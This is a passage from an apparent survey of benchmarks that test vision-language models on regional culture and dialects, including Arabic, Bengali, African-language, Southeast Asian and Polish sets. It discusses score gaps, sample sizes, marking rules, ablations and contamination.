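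Global benchmarks have far fewer Arab pictures. By Alwajih and colleagues' count, CVQA has about 200, all from Egypt, and ALM-bench, a set of questions in 100 languages, has 168 from Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt. They count 272 Egyptian pictures in CultureVerse and seven Libyan ones, which are too few for a meaningful Libyan score. The Arab total in CultureVerse may be higher than their count, because a set covering 188 countries or regions is unlikely to leave out every other Arab country.

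### What an average hides

Suppose a benchmark had questions in the same proportions as Pearl's pictures. A model gets 80% right for every country except the five with the fewest pictures, where it gets 40%. The usual total is a pooled average, which counts every question once. If *n* is a country's number of questions and *s* is the model's score on them, the pooled average is

Σ(*n* × *s*) / Σ*n*

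The five countries supply only 5% of the questions, so the pooled average is still 77.9%, only about two points below that of a model that scored 80% everywhere. Weighting the 19 country scores equally gives an average of 69.5%, which makes the failure in those five countries much easier to notice.

Giving each country equal weight, however, gives a lot of influence to scores based on very few questions. If the benchmark had 1,000 questions, 197 would be about Jordan and seven about Tunisia, so each Tunisian question would count 28 times as much as each Jordanian one. A model that answered four of the seven Tunisian questions correctly would score 57%, but its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 90%. For Jordan, a score of 80% would have a margin of error of less than six percentage points.

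Comparing two countries takes more questions than scoring one. When scores are near 50%, a ten-point gap exceeds its margin of error only if each country has at least about 190 questions. The safest practice is to publish each country's score and number of questions, along with both averages.

### Six tasks from UNESCO's heritage list

Schneider, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *GIMMICK Globally Inclusive Multimodal Multitask Cultural Knowledge Benchmarking*, compared regions on a much larger scale. They took 728 cultural practices across 144 countries from UNESCO's list of intangible heritage, which includes Indonesia's Saman dance and Congolese rumba. GPT-4o used UNESCO's descriptions to draft the questions about pictures, and trained annotators chose which to keep. They tested 31 models, 20 of which accept images.

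The table shows GPT-4o's results on five of the six tasks. For the last three, the model received the pictures and the name of the practice.

| Task | Questions | Western Europe and North America | Sub-Saharan Africa | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer an open question about a picture | 2,233 | 31.6 | 17.4 | 14.2 |
| Answer an open question about a ten-second video | 1,809 | 39.0 | 23.7 | 15.3 |
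| Describe the practice | 728 | 57.2 | 51.4 | 5.8 |
| Choose its country from four | 982 | 96.2 | 100.0 | −3.8 |
| Choose its region from four | 759 | 85.0 | 94.2 | −9.2 |

The sixth task was to name the practice, and Schneider and colleagues found only minor regional differences there.

Schneider and colleagues report score gaps of up to 14.72 points between questions about Western Europe and North America and questions about sub-Saharan Africa. This figure matches the difference between the two largest open models' average scores on the picture questions, 24.04% for the Western region and 9.32% for the African one. The same two models have a wider gap in the video results, 16.5 points. The picture questions include 285 about the Western region and 397 about the African one, so the 14.72-point gap has a margin of error of about six points. The gap is therefore very unlikely to come from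 chance in the choice of questions, though its exact size is uncertain.

Scores for single countries are imprecise because there are about 15 picture questions per country on average, which gives a margin of error of more than 20 points. Schneider and colleagues warn against judging individual countries by these scores.

The gap reverses when models only have to identify the region a practice comes from. Averaged over all models, accuracy was 90.1% for African practices and 78.8% for Western ones. Schneider and colleagues suggest that non-Western practices look and sound more distinctive. The borders of the regions may also affect the scores. UNESCO puts Greece and Austria in the Western group, and Bulgaria and Slovenia in the Eastern European one, so a model could recognise a practice as Balkan or Alpine and still choose the wrong group.

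Choosing the country is easier because many of the practices' names indicate it, as in "Sodai straw garden making in Lithuania". When models were given only the pictures, average accuracy fell from 91.9% to 80.1%, but it was still slightly higher for African practices than for Western ones.

"Western" also means different things in different benchmarks. GIMMICK covers 144 countries and uses UNESCO's grouping, which puts Turkey in the Western region. Canada is the only North American country in that region, and the United States isn't in the benchmark. CulturalVQA includes the United States and groups Turkey with Iran, Ethiopia, Nigeria and Rwanda. A reported gap between Western and non-Western countries can therefore count Turkey on either side, depending on the benchmark.

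### CulturalVQA and the problem of comparing topics

CulturalVQA's 2024 results, though now dated, were among the first to show a large regional gap. Nayak and colleagues chose 11 countries to represent different cultural groups in the World Values Survey, an international study of people's beliefs, and deliberately included several African and Islamic countries. GPT-4o scored 67% and 72% on the two North American countries and between 43% and 56% on the African ones. If the 2,378 questions were divided evenly, each country would have about 216, and even the smallest difference between the two regions, 67% against 56%, would be slightly larger than its margin of error of about nine points.

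Nayak and colleagues also found that closed models did better on CulturalVQA's questions about rituals and traditions than on those about food and drink. Schneider and colleagues found the opposite on GIMMICK, where closed models scored 30% on food and 8% on rituals. The difference probably comes from the questions, because a GIMMICK question about a ritual often requires a rare local name, while a CulturalVQA question about food may ask which city a dish comes from.

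The 30% for food also shows how sensitive an equal-weight average can be to a region with few questions. It is the mean of six regional scores. Five are between 18% and 28%, but Latin America and the Caribbean has 68% on only six questions. Weighting every question equally instead of every region lowers the food score to about 27%.

### Eleven countries in Southeast Asia

Pranav, Pandey and colleagues (2025), in *Rice-VL*, looked for score gaps within Southeast Asia. They built more than 28,000 questions on about 7,000 pictures from 11 countries in the region. All six models they tested scored lowest on Timor-Leste. Claude 3 Opus scored 0.82 on Thailand and 0.40 on Timor-Leste, and GPT-4o scored 0.72 and 0.26.

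These scores aren't simple percentages of correct answers. A judge model marks each reply for relevance (0 or 1), cultural understanding (0 or 1) and naming the right country (0, 1 or 2), and the score is

(relevance + understanding + country/2) / 3

A model that answers correctly without mentioning the country gets only 0.67. The judge, Qwen2.5-VL 7B, is also one of the six models tested.

Pranav and colleagues ran the questions again after adding the sentence "This is a Southeast Asian setting". GPT-4o's score for Timor-Leste rose from 0.26 to 0.71, while its score for Thailand fell from 0.72 to 0.49, the lowest of the 11 countries. There is no obvious reason why this sentence would make a model worse at questions about Thai culture, so the two new scores may have been swapped in the table. If so, GPT-4o scored 0.71 for Thailand, almost the same as before, and 0.49 for Timor-Leste. If the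 scores are correct as printed, the ranking of countries depends heavily on the wording of the prompt.

In a second task, drawing a box around a cultural object, Cambodia rather than Timor-Leste came last with all six models tested. Qwen2.5-VL 7B scored 0.53 for Cambodia and 0.20 for Timor-Leste on the questions, but its boxes overlapped the correct ones by an average of 0.31 for Cambodia and 0.43 for Timor-Leste. The hardest country can therefore differ between tasks, even for the same model.

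All the models in these three studies date from early 2025 or before, so their scores don't show how large the gaps are for current frontier models. Nayak and colleagues found that scores on non-Western countries rose steeply across models released between 2023 and 2024, so old gaps may be a poor guide to current ones.

### Why different questions leave the cause open

Pranav and colleagues attribute Timor-Leste's low scores to its limited presence in training data. That is plausible, but they didn't measure it, and the scores would look the same if the Timorese questions were simply harder. A common model of test scores makes the problem clear. If *p* is the probability of a correct answer, *k* is how much a model knows about a region and *d* is the difficulty of a question, then

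log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *k* − *d*

Lowering *k* by 1 for a region has exactly the same effect as raising *d* by 1 for all the questions about it. Adding more questions of the same kind makes the estimate of the gap more precise but doesn't separate the two causes. Testing more models doesn't separate them either if all of the models could know less about the region.

Comparing two models on the same questions can be more informative, because the questions are equally hard for both. But the result depends on how the gap is measured. Schneider and colleagues conclude that larger models tend to have smaller gaps. On the picture questions, the smallest open models scored 11.1% for the Western region and 3.7% for the African one, while the closed models scored 25.0% and 12.6%. The relative gap shrinks, since the African score rises from a third of the Western score to about half, but the gap in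 percentage points grows from 7.4 to 12.4.

### Testing the explanations

Schneider and colleagues measured how predictable the correct answers were for two Qwen models. Answers to African and Arab questions were less predictable than answers to Western, Eastern European and Asian ones, as one would expect if the training data contained less about those regions. However, a rare local word can also be hard to predict even when a model has learned a lot about the practice itself.

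The description task provides better evidence, because models had to describe the same practices from pictures alone and from the name alone. GPT-4o's gap between the Western and African regions was 17.9 points with pictures and 6.1 with names, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was 18.3 and 6.3. Gemini 1.5 Flash's gap fell only from 20.1 to 16.4. GPT-4o and Claude could apparently describe African practices from their names much better than they could recognise them in photographs. Their training data may have included too few captioned pictures of these practices, or the photographs may be less revealing. The name-only gap may also be unusually small because the judge compares each description with UNESCO's own text, which is freely available online and may have been in the models' training data for every region.

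Telling models the country had a similar effect. GPT-4o's gap on the picture questions fell from 14.2 to 8.6 points, but the gap for the two largest open models fell only from 14.7 to 13.2.

Scores may differ between regions because some regions' questions are harder or worse written. One of CulturalVQA's published examples asks at which famous event a German dish is often served (Oktoberfest), while another asks what Rwandans call a kind of dance show (*guhamiriza*). A model could know as much about Rwanda as about Germany and get only the German question right.

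The broad mix of topics doesn't explain the score gap between Western and African questions in GIMMICK. On the ten most common topics, the gap is about 13 points for the two largest open models, and it would be about 14 if the African questions had the Western mix of topics. Rituals, which are hard for models, make up 20% of the African questions on these topics and only 8% of the Western ones, but the African questions also include many about musical instruments, which are relatively easy. Questions within a topic may still differ in difficulty between regions.

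The picture questions are marked strictly by a program that accepts an answer only if it begins with the exact answer in the key. A model that spelled "Fichee-Chambalaalla", an Ethiopian New Year festival, differently from the key would get no credit. This probably lowers scores most for names with several English spellings. When GPT-4o judged the answers instead and could give partial credit, the closed models' African score rose from 50% of their Western score to 69%. Some of that rise comes from the partial credit itself, but the African score was still 16 points lower than the Western one.

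Each question in CulturalVQA has between one and five accepted answers, depending on how many annotators were available. If the judge accepts a match with any of them, questions from countries with more annotators are easier to get right.

In GIMMICK, models chose the right country for African practices at least as well as for Western ones, even though the three wrong options came from the same region as the right answer. This suggests that African practices are not especially easy to confuse with those of neighbouring countries, but the test is weak because the wrong options need not be close neighbours. The African region has 40 countries, and the wrong options for Congolese rumba were Togo, Namibia and Nigeria, none of which borders either Congo. The question would be harder if it included a neighbour such as Angola.

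GIMMICK's 18 annotators came from all six regions but can't have covered all 144 countries, so people from other countries must have checked many of the questions. Pranav and colleagues report six annotators and 720 hours of work for their 28,000 questions, or about a minute and a half each. With six people for 11 countries, some countries probably had no annotator of their own. The plan called for at least five pictures of each of 140 subjects per country, or at least 7,700 in total, but the collection has only about 7,000. If the missing pictures are mainly from poorly documented countries such as Timor-Leste, those countries' scores are based on a narrower range of subjects.

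### Designs that could separate the causes

Each explanation predicts something different, and researchers could test the predictions by changing one thing at a time.

| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Less training data | Use a model with public training data and compare concepts that appear in it equally often | The gap between regions nearly disappears |
| Badly written questions | Have people from each country answer its questions without seeing the key | Local people do worse on the low-scoring country's questions |
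| Strict marking | Have speakers of the local languages mark the same answers again | The gap shrinks |
| Confusable neighbours | Ask each question once with distractors from nearby countries and once with distant ones | The gap is much smaller with distant ones |
| Different annotators | Have several people per country write questions independently from the same templates | Scores vary as much between writers as between countries |

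Testing local people finds faulty questions, but it doesn't fully show whether the questions for different countries are equally difficult. A Norwegian and a Ghanaian might each get 90% on questions about their own country, even if the Ghanaian questions are about much less widely known things. Researchers could also test outsiders, as Baek and colleagues did for Korea with K-Viscuit, and compare how far they fall behind local people in each country. Outsiders aren't neutral judges, since someone in Peru has probably seen more films and news about Europe than about West Africa. But their results would still show how much of a model's score gap between two countries resembles the gap among people who live in neither.

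## Tests in dialects and local languages

If researchers keep the picture and the correct answer the same and change only the language, they can rule out differences between questions as the cause of a score gap. Language matters a great deal in a test of Arab culture, because the dialects Arabs speak differ from Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) and from one another.

### What a question in the standard language hides

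Arabic speakers often have several names for the same thing. For example, some people call a pudding *meghli* and others call it *karawya*. One word can also have different meanings. *JEEM* (Kadaoui, Atwany and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an Emirati question about how many *tarrad* are visible in a picture. In the Emirates a *tarrad* is a small motorboat, but in Modern Standard Arabic the word means a cruiser, a type of warship. A model that reads the question as Modern Standard Arabic might answer "none" even if the picture shows many motorboats.

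A Moroccan question from the same benchmark asks whether the people in the *kuzina* (kitchen) are men or women. The MSA word is *matbakh*, so a benchmark with questions only in MSA, such as Pearl, can't show whether a model would understand the Moroccan question. CVQA has each question in English and a local language, but its only Arabic questions are Egyptian.

JEEM covers Jordan, the Emirates, Egypt and Morocco. A speaker of the local dialect describes a picture, first in dialect and then in Modern Standard Arabic. Another speaker reads the description without seeing the picture and writes five questions in dialect, and someone who can see the picture answers them. The procedure imitates a blind person asking a digital assistant about a photograph, so the question writers ask about things they don't know.

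The 2025 version has 2,178 pictures and 10,890 question-answer pairs, exactly five per picture. In the published paper, Kadaoui, Atwany and colleagues (2026) count 18 more Emirati pictures but the same number of pairs, so they may not have updated the pair count.

Many of JEEM's questions need little cultural knowledge, such as what the people on a roof are wearing or whether something is cooking on the stove. These questions test a model's ability to read and write a dialect more than its knowledge of local customs. The other task, writing a caption for the picture, leaves more room for cultural detail.

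### The same picture in several languages

*Many Dialects, Many Languages, One Cultural Lens* (Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026) introduces BanglaVerse, a benchmark built from 1,152 pictures of Bengali food, history, politics, films and other subjects. Each picture has a caption and about two multiple-choice questions. For a picture of a farmer with cattle, one question asks whether he is threshing rice, ploughing, storing grain or preparing fodder. Every caption and question is available in standard Bangla, English, Hindi, Urdu and the dialects of Barishal, Chittagong, Noakhali, Rangpur and Sylhet.

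The table shows how far scores fell from standard Bangla to the average of the five dialects. Captions are scored on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Model | Multiple-choice questions | Captions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | −2.3 | −14.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −2.9 | −12.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −1.7 | −10.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −1.9 | −7.1 |

Qwen3-VL-8B is an exception. Its captions scored about one point higher in dialect than in standard Bangla, but its standard Bangla captions were the worst of any model.

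On the multiple-choice questions, changing the dialect lowered the models' scores less than changing the language did. The six models averaged 59.4% in English, 57.4% in standard Bangla, 54.0% in Hindi and 50.1% in Urdu. Scores varied much more by subject, from 77% on food to 34% on media and films when the models saw no worked examples. Sayeedi and colleagues conclude that the main weakness is missing cultural knowledge, though the film questions may simply be harder.

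The gap is much wider for many African languages. For *Afri-MCQA*, Tonja, Anand and colleagues (2026) had native speakers write about 7,500 questions in 15 languages from 12 countries. Each question also exists in English, and the writers recorded their questions and answers as speech. The table gives accuracy on the written, four-option multiple-choice questions. The last two columns show how much of its above-chance score each model lost when the language changed from English to an African language, first on these questions and then on AfriMMLU, a text-only test of general knowledge.

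| Model | English | African languages | Share lost, Afri-MCQA | Share lost, AfriMMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.7% | 76.3% | 4% | 15% |
| Gemma 3n 4B | 55.2% | 41.5% | 45% | 66% |
| Gemma 3n 2B | 51.5% | 40.3% | 42% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 49.8% | 31.3% | 75% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 50.7% | 31.0% | 77% | 76% |

The gaps between English and African-language scores on AfriMMLU, a similar text test and Afri-MCQA all mostly measure language. Tonja and colleagues treat the gap on the two text tests as a measure of poor language understanding, and the gap on Afri-MCQA as a measure of missing cultural knowledge. Because the first is larger, they suggest that language is the main limitation. But the Qwen models lost fewer points on Afri-MCQA mainly because their English scores were closer to chance. As a share of their score above chance, they lost about the same on both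 kinds of test. Even Gemini got 21% of the cultural questions wrong in English, which is a better sign of missing knowledge.

When open questions in African languages were spoken instead of written, the smaller models' scores fell to between 2% and 5%. The Qwen models identified the language of a recording 2% to 4% of the time, less often than random guessing among 15 languages would, and the smaller models' transcripts were mostly wrong. These scores are weak evidence about cultural knowledge, because the models probably did not understand the questions. Gemini scored about as well on spoken questions as on written ones.

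A high score does not always mean that a model understands the question. Mousi, Dalvi and colleagues (2026), in *Once Correct, Still Wrong*, gave models one true and two false statements about each picture, in English, MSA, Egyptian and Levantine Arabic. For a picture of a *khanjar*, a traditional dagger, the false statements call it a ceremonial sword and a hunting knife. AIN, a model built for Arabic, accepted 97% of the true statements in dialect, but on 79% of those items it also accepted at least one false statement. Flipping a coin for each statement would produce this error 75% of the time. In general, the models made this error more often in MSA than in English, and most often in dialect.

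Models also scored lowest on dialect questions in PoVisLE, the benchmark with private photographs, but that score alone can't show how much of the difficulty came from the language of the questions and how much from their content.

### Choosing an answer and writing one

A model can answer a multiple-choice question in dialect without being able to write the dialect. The clearest evidence comes from ArabCulture-Dialogue, a text-only benchmark described by Al Kautsar, Almheiri and colleagues (2026) in *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues*. It contains 3,471 short conversations from 13 Arab countries, each in both Modern Standard Arabic and the local dialect. The model has to choose the next line from three options.

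MBZUAI, the Abu Dhabi university where most of the team works, describes one conversation in its article *AI can spot the right answer at an Emirati wedding* (2026). The conversation is about a man who carries an incense burner among wedding guests. The right answer is that he is perfuming them as an honour, and the wrong answers are that he is disinfecting the hall or staging a folk performance.

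GPT-5 chose correctly 94.3% of the time in Modern Standard Arabic and 94.8% in dialect, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94.2% and 93.9%. The researchers then asked the models to continue a conversation in a particular dialect. A language-identification program classified only 45% of GPT-5's replies and 51% of Gemini's as the requested dialect.

The program used to identify dialects may have been too strict. According to MBZUAI, GPT-5 scored zero for the dialects of the Emirates, Libya, Sudan and Yemen, which would happen if the program rarely labelled any text as those dialects. When GPT-5 was asked to write in Modern Standard Arabic (MSA), the program labelled the result as MSA only 72% of the time. Running it on lines written by native speakers would show how often its labels are wrong.

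JEEM shows a similar pattern for captions. People rated each caption from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the image, how relevant and fluent it was, and how authentic the dialect sounded. Three people rated each Jordanian, Egyptian and Moroccan caption, but only one rated each Emirati caption. Kadaoui and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge the answers to questions. The table shows GPT-4o's scores.

| Dialect | Caption matches picture (people) | Caption sounds authentic (people) | Answer matches picture (GPT-4) | Answer sounds authentic (GPT-4) |
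|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moroccan | 4.65 | 4.41 | 3.52 | 4.56 |
| Egyptian | 4.43 | 4.45 | 3.26 | 4.54 |
| Jordanian | 4.05 | 3.27 | 3.56 | 4.26 |
| Emirati | 3.24 | 2.20 | 3.64 | 3.87 |

Emirati ranks last for authenticity on both captions and answers. For matching the picture, it ranks last on captions but first on answers. The comparison between dialects is rough because each country has its own pictures and raters.

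A smaller test is more informative because it used the same 25 pictures in every dialect. Kadaoui and colleagues found that the two models able to write dialect used only Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) in 81% of the Emirati captions and 18% of the Jordanian ones, but in none of the Egyptian or Moroccan ones. Since the pictures were the same, the difference must come from the language.

Writing in dialect didn't make GPT-4o's captions much less accurate. GPT-4 scored how well the captions matched the same 350 pictures, giving 3.67 to those in MSA and an average of about 3.6 to those in dialect. BanglaVerse's caption scores dropped a lot in dialect, but they combine relevance with clarity, conciseness and creativity, so a caption in clumsy dialect can lose marks even if it describes the picture correctly.

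Text-only results may not carry over to images. A conversation describes the wedding in words, but a model given a photograph has to recognise the incense burner before it can use any information about it. It may also have learned a dialect word from text without connecting it to a picture. *DialectGen* (2025) gives some reason to expect this. In tests of 17 models that generate pictures or videos from text, dialect prompts lowered scores by up to 39% for pictures and up to 48% for videos. The effect on a VLM could be quite different, since VLMs answer questions about images rather than generate them. A picture can also help, since a model shown a harbour full of small boats may infer what *tarrad* means.

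### Valid answers that lose marks

GIMMICK's exact-match scoring, which penalises alternative spellings, would also reject synonyms, such as *meghli* when the answer key says *karawya*. Measures that count shared words also penalise synonyms in longer answers. In JEEM, four such measures had correlations of only 0.11 to 0.20 with human ratings of captions. DCScore, which breaks a caption into separate facts and checks each one, reached 0.41, which is better but still far from reliable.

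The lack of standard spelling in Arabic dialects is also a problem. ArabCulture-Dialogue contains 30,894 different written words in dialect and 22,116 in MSA, although the dialect text is slightly shorter. Al Kautsar and colleagues suggest that nonstandard spelling explains the difference, but within most countries the two vocabularies are about the same size. The Egyptian conversations, for instance, have 4,100 different words in dialect and 4,246 in MSA. Most of the extra words must therefore come from differences between countries. An answer key written by a Jordanian may be a poor guide to marking a Moroccan's answer, even if each spells consistently.

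A language model used as a judge can accept synonyms and unusual spellings, but its scores may be biased. When GPT-5 judged translations from Modern Standard Arabic into dialect, it rated those by native speakers 3.86 out of 5 and its own 4.53. It may have favoured its own style. It may also have penalised the native speakers for departing from the original wording, since they had been told to avoid literal translation. In BanglaVerse, experts checked and approved the judge's marking of 100 outputs, but these were all in standard Bangla, so the check doesn't show that the judge can mark Sylheti or Chittagonian fairly.

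Human ratings also depend on the scoring rules. In the first version of JEEM, captions by Palo, an open model, got 5.00 for fluency and 1.00 for authenticity in Emirati. In the published version, Palo's fluency fell to 1.16 and GPT-4o's fell from 4.88 to 2.20, while both models' other ratings stayed the same. The team probably switched between two defensible rules, first counting good Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) as fluent and later counting it as a failure to write Emirati.

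The list of accepted names for an object has to come from people who know it, because accepting any name that an Arabic speaker might use would be too lenient. Kadaoui and colleagues showed a picture of Omani halwa, a Gulf sweet, to all four of their teams. The Emirati annotator named it correctly, the Jordanian called it *karawya*, and the Egyptian and the Moroccan took it for a chocolate dessert. GPT-4o described it as similar to *meghli*, which is another name for *karawya*. A marker who relied on the Jordanian caption would have given the model credit.

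### Separating three causes of a low score

A model can score lower in dialect because it misinterprets the question, lacks information about the concept, or gives a valid local name that the grader rejects. Testing for each cause requires a separate comparison.

| Cause | Comparison | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't understand the question | Ask the same question in dialect and in English, and have the model answer in English both times | Only the dialect version fails |
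| The model doesn't know the concept | Ask in the language the model handles best, and have people mark the answers | The model still fails |
| The marker rejects a valid name | Have people who know the object re-mark the same dialect answers | Many answers change from wrong to right |

In an invented example, a model answers 100 open questions about Emirati pictures, first in English and then in dialect. Emiratis who speak English accept 60 of the English answers and 52 of the dialect answers, but an automatic marker accepts only 40 of the dialect answers. Of the 60 points lost under automatic marking, 12 come from strict marking, eight from the change of language, and 40 from gaps in the model's knowledge or recognition. This assumes that the automatic marker errs only by rejecting correct answers. A researcher could test whether the eight points were lost in reading or writing the dialect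 by asking the questions in dialect and letting the model answer in English.

Multiple-choice questions largely remove the marking problem because the model only has to give a letter. The small drops in score on BanglaVerse's questions are therefore better evidence about understanding than the large drops on its captions. But the answer options are also in dialect, so a model may understand the question and misread an option.

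A model may also understand a question and know the fact, but fail to recall it in that language. Tonja and colleagues raise this possibility for African languages. Easy questions in the same dialect, such as how many people are in the picture, would help identify these cases. If the model answers the easy questions but fails the cultural ones only when they are in dialect, poor understanding of the language is a less likely explanation.

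To test the third cause, Tonja and colleagues had bilingual speakers mark 50 open answers in each of eight languages, accepting valid alternatives. By these marks, Gemini did better in the African languages than in English, although it had done slightly worse in them on the multiple-choice questions. This would be consistent with Gemini knowing the local names better than their English equivalents. Counting the answers that the automatic judge wrongly rejected would measure the marking problem directly.

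### Translated and originally written questions

Comparisons between languages work only if every version of a question has the same meaning, and translation is the easiest way to achieve this. A small language model trained on pairs of standard and dialect sentences converted BanglaVerse's standard Bangla text into each dialect. One native speaker per dialect checked 90 items, less than 3% of that dialect's total. Across all nine languages and dialects, the checkers rated 92.6% of the sampled items flawless.

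Errors in the rest could raise or lower the scores. If the program left a sentence close to standard Bangla, the test would underestimate the effect of dialect, but if it garbled the sentence, a model would lose marks on a question that no speaker would ask. Mousi and colleagues also used automatic translation for their Egyptian and Levantine statements, so awkward wording could explain part of the rise in false acceptances.

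Human translators make fewer mistakes of this kind, but the original still influences their wording. For ArabCulture-Dialogue, a GPT model drafted the conversations in MSA, and native speakers revised them and put them into dialect. Al Kautsar and colleagues acknowledge that traces of MSA sentence structure remain. This may make the dialect version easier for a model that handles MSA well, and could partly explain why GPT-5 did equally well in both. A translated question may also be on a subject that doesn't suit the dialect. *DialectalArabicMMLU* (2025) has 3,000 academic and professional questions that people translated into five dialects, but many Arabs would discuss such subjects in MSA or English.

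Questions that speakers write in dialect from the start avoid these problems. For this reason, JEEM's annotators wrote their captions in dialect first. But Moroccans and Emiratis then ask different questions about different pictures, so the scores for their dialects aren't directly comparable. JEEM also has no MSA version of its questions, so it can't measure how much the dialect lowers a model's score.

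A benchmark could combine the two approaches by having speakers write questions in dialect first and then translate them into MSA and English. Afri-MCQA comes close, because the same native speakers wrote both versions of each question. Translating from dialect can still give away an answer. For example, if a question asks what an Emirati uses a *mabkhara* for, and the English version calls it an "incense burner", only the Emirati version tests whether the model knows the word.

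## Tests that remove the image, the question or part of the knowledge

An ablation removes one part of a test item and leaves the rest unchanged. If the score falls, the model was using that part; if it hardly changes, the model can do without it, even if the benchmark's builders meant it to be necessary. Researchers can also replace the image with less information, such as the name of a country, to find out how much of the image a model needs.

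| What the model receives | What a high score suggests |
|---|---|
| The question without the image (text-only test) | The wording and general knowledge are enough |
| The image and the answer options without the question | Only one option fits the picture |
| The question and the country's name, without the image | The image mainly serves to identify the country |
| The question with the object's name in place of the image | The model knows the fact, so its errors with the picture probably come from recognition |

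If a model can answer an item without seeing the question, the item may still test whether the model recognises what is in the picture, but it does not test whether the model has the knowledge the question asks for.

### PoVisLE without the image

In *Jako Tako or Fluent?*, Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues (2026) ran both tests on PoVisLE, a benchmark of Polish culture and language. It has 1,117 images and 2,366 questions on subjects such as food, history, idioms and spelling, and annotators wrote every question by hand. They tested models on 1,960 of the questions (643 multiple-choice, 714 yes/no and 603 open). The overall score is the unweighted average of the scores on the three types. Multiple-choice questions use circular evaluation, so a model gets credit only if it chooses the right option in every rotation of the options.

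The team counts 16 models, although five appear twice, with step-by-step reasoning on and off. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B came first, with 71.45%. The table shows the six versions used in the ablation tests.

| Model | Overall | Overall, no image | Overall, no question | Multiple choice | Multiple choice, no image | Multiple choice, no question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B, reasoning | 71.45% | 31.80% | 35.84% | 65.94% | 29.08% | 55.99% |
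| Gemma 4 31B, reasoning | 66.78% | 28.54% | 34.58% | 64.07% | 24.11% | 51.79% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.93% | 27.94% | 32.91% | 62.52% | 23.95% | 47.74% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.57% | 17.89% | 32.80% | 61.28% | 4.35% | 53.03% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 58.60% | 21.45% | 30.86% | 56.45% | 11.82% | 39.50% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 58.25% | 26.25% | 30.55% | 45.26% | 18.97% | 39.97% |
| Random guessing | 16.79% | | | 0.38% | | |

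Without the image, scores on the yes/no questions fell to between 48% and 54%, close to guessing. On the open questions, Qwen scored highest at 12.11%, so it still gave the exact answer to about 73 questions without seeing the pictures.

The multiple-choice results are harder to interpret. Random guessing passes only 0.38% of the questions, but a model that consistently prefers one option passes whenever that option is correct. The questions have 4.29 options on average, so consistent guessing would score at least 23%. Without the image, GPT-5.4 scores 23.95%, which is far above random guessing but no better than consistent guessing, and Qwen scores 29.08%, which is only a little better.

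Claude Sonnet 5's 4.35% is well below both, possibly because it declined to answer or changed its choice when the options moved. Its overall score fell further than any other model's, but this doesn't show that it relies on images more than the others do.

The same effect makes the gains from reasoning harder to interpret. Turning reasoning on raised Gemma's multiple-choice score by 7.6 points with the image and by 12.3 points without it. Since reasoning can't supply the missing image, it may have helped Gemma rule out unlikely options, or simply make the same choice each time. Some of the gain with the image could have the same cause.

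### PoVisLE without the question

When the team removed the question and kept the image and options, multiple-choice scores fell by only 5 to 17 points. Qwen with reasoning still scored 55.99%. Even allowing for consistent guessing, it kept about three-quarters of its advantage over a guesser.

In an invented example, a picture shows a plate of pierogi, and the question asks which of four dishes is both visible and traditional on Christmas Eve. If the other three dishes look nothing like pierogi, the model only has to match the picture to a name. Recognising a Polish dish takes some cultural knowledge, but the model doesn't need to know anything about Christmas Eve. The annotation guidelines give an example of a question that would resist this shortcut. The picture shows a man, and the question asks which sport his wife is known for. With four sports as options, the picture alone wouldn't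 favour any of them.

Kołos and colleagues also suggest that some options fit the picture better than others, or that some distractors are implausible. They had tried to prevent this during construction by giving models the images and options without the questions, and reviewing every item with a success rate above about 60%. Annotators then replaced distractors, added options or turned the item into an open question. The high scores in the table were measured after these changes. The open questions avoid the problem, since no model got any of them right when the question was removed, but they also require exact Polish spelling and grammar.

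Kołos and colleagues single out dialects and regionalisms as the weakest category, but they print scores only for the seven broad categories. The dialect group has 70 questions (30 yes/no, 21 open and 19 multiple-choice). If a model scored about 50% on each type, the average would have a margin of error of about 12 points. Dialect is also one of 29 subcategories, and with so many small groups, one could easily come last by chance. Dialect may well be the hardest subject, but showing this would take several hundred questions.

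### Private photographs and memorised pictures

A text-only test doesn't detect a model that has memorised the picture, because the model fails without the image and answers with it by recalling a caption from its training data. PoVisLE therefore includes 321 photographs from annotators' own collections, alongside 785 from Wikimedia Commons and 11 from other sources. It records where each picture came from so that researchers can compare scores by source, but it doesn't report a comparison.

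CVQA found only small differences between contributors' photographs and web images, but the two sets also showed different subjects. PoVisLE could have the same problem if annotators mostly photographed street signs and food while the Wikimedia images showed monuments. A fairer comparison would pair a private and a public picture of the same building or dish and ask the same question about both. It would also need models trained before the private photographs appeared online, since publishing a benchmark makes its pictures available for training.

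Searching training data for similar pictures can be inconclusive. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026) compared a set of medical test images with a public collection of figures from medical articles. One similarity program found an extremely close match for 19.8% of the test images, and another for 4.2%. When the researchers looked at the matches, they found the same kind of scan from the same angle, but of different patients. Tourist photographs would cause similar false alarms, because thousands of people photograph a famous castle from the same bridge.

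*Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation* (2025) describes a way to detect contamination without the training data. The method alters image-question pairs and checks whether the model's score drops. In the paper's tests, scores dropped more for models that had been trained on more of the benchmark. The method would be difficult to apply to cultural items, because changing the shape of a headdress or the pattern of a cloth may produce something that no community wears. A model could then fail because the altered object makes no sense, even if it was never trained on the original picture.

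### The same fact in words and in pictures

Removing the image shows whether a model needs it, but not whether the model would know the answer if someone named the object. Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *BLEnD-Vis*, tested this by asking about the same facts in three ways. They started from BLEnD, a text-only collection of everyday facts from 16 countries and regions, and made 21,782 multiple-choice questions in each format. One fact is that jelly is a common snack for preschool children in West Java:

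- The original question names West Java and asks which snack is common there.
- The reworded question names jelly and asks where it is a common snack.
- The image question shows a picture of jelly, calls it "this snack" and asks where it is common.

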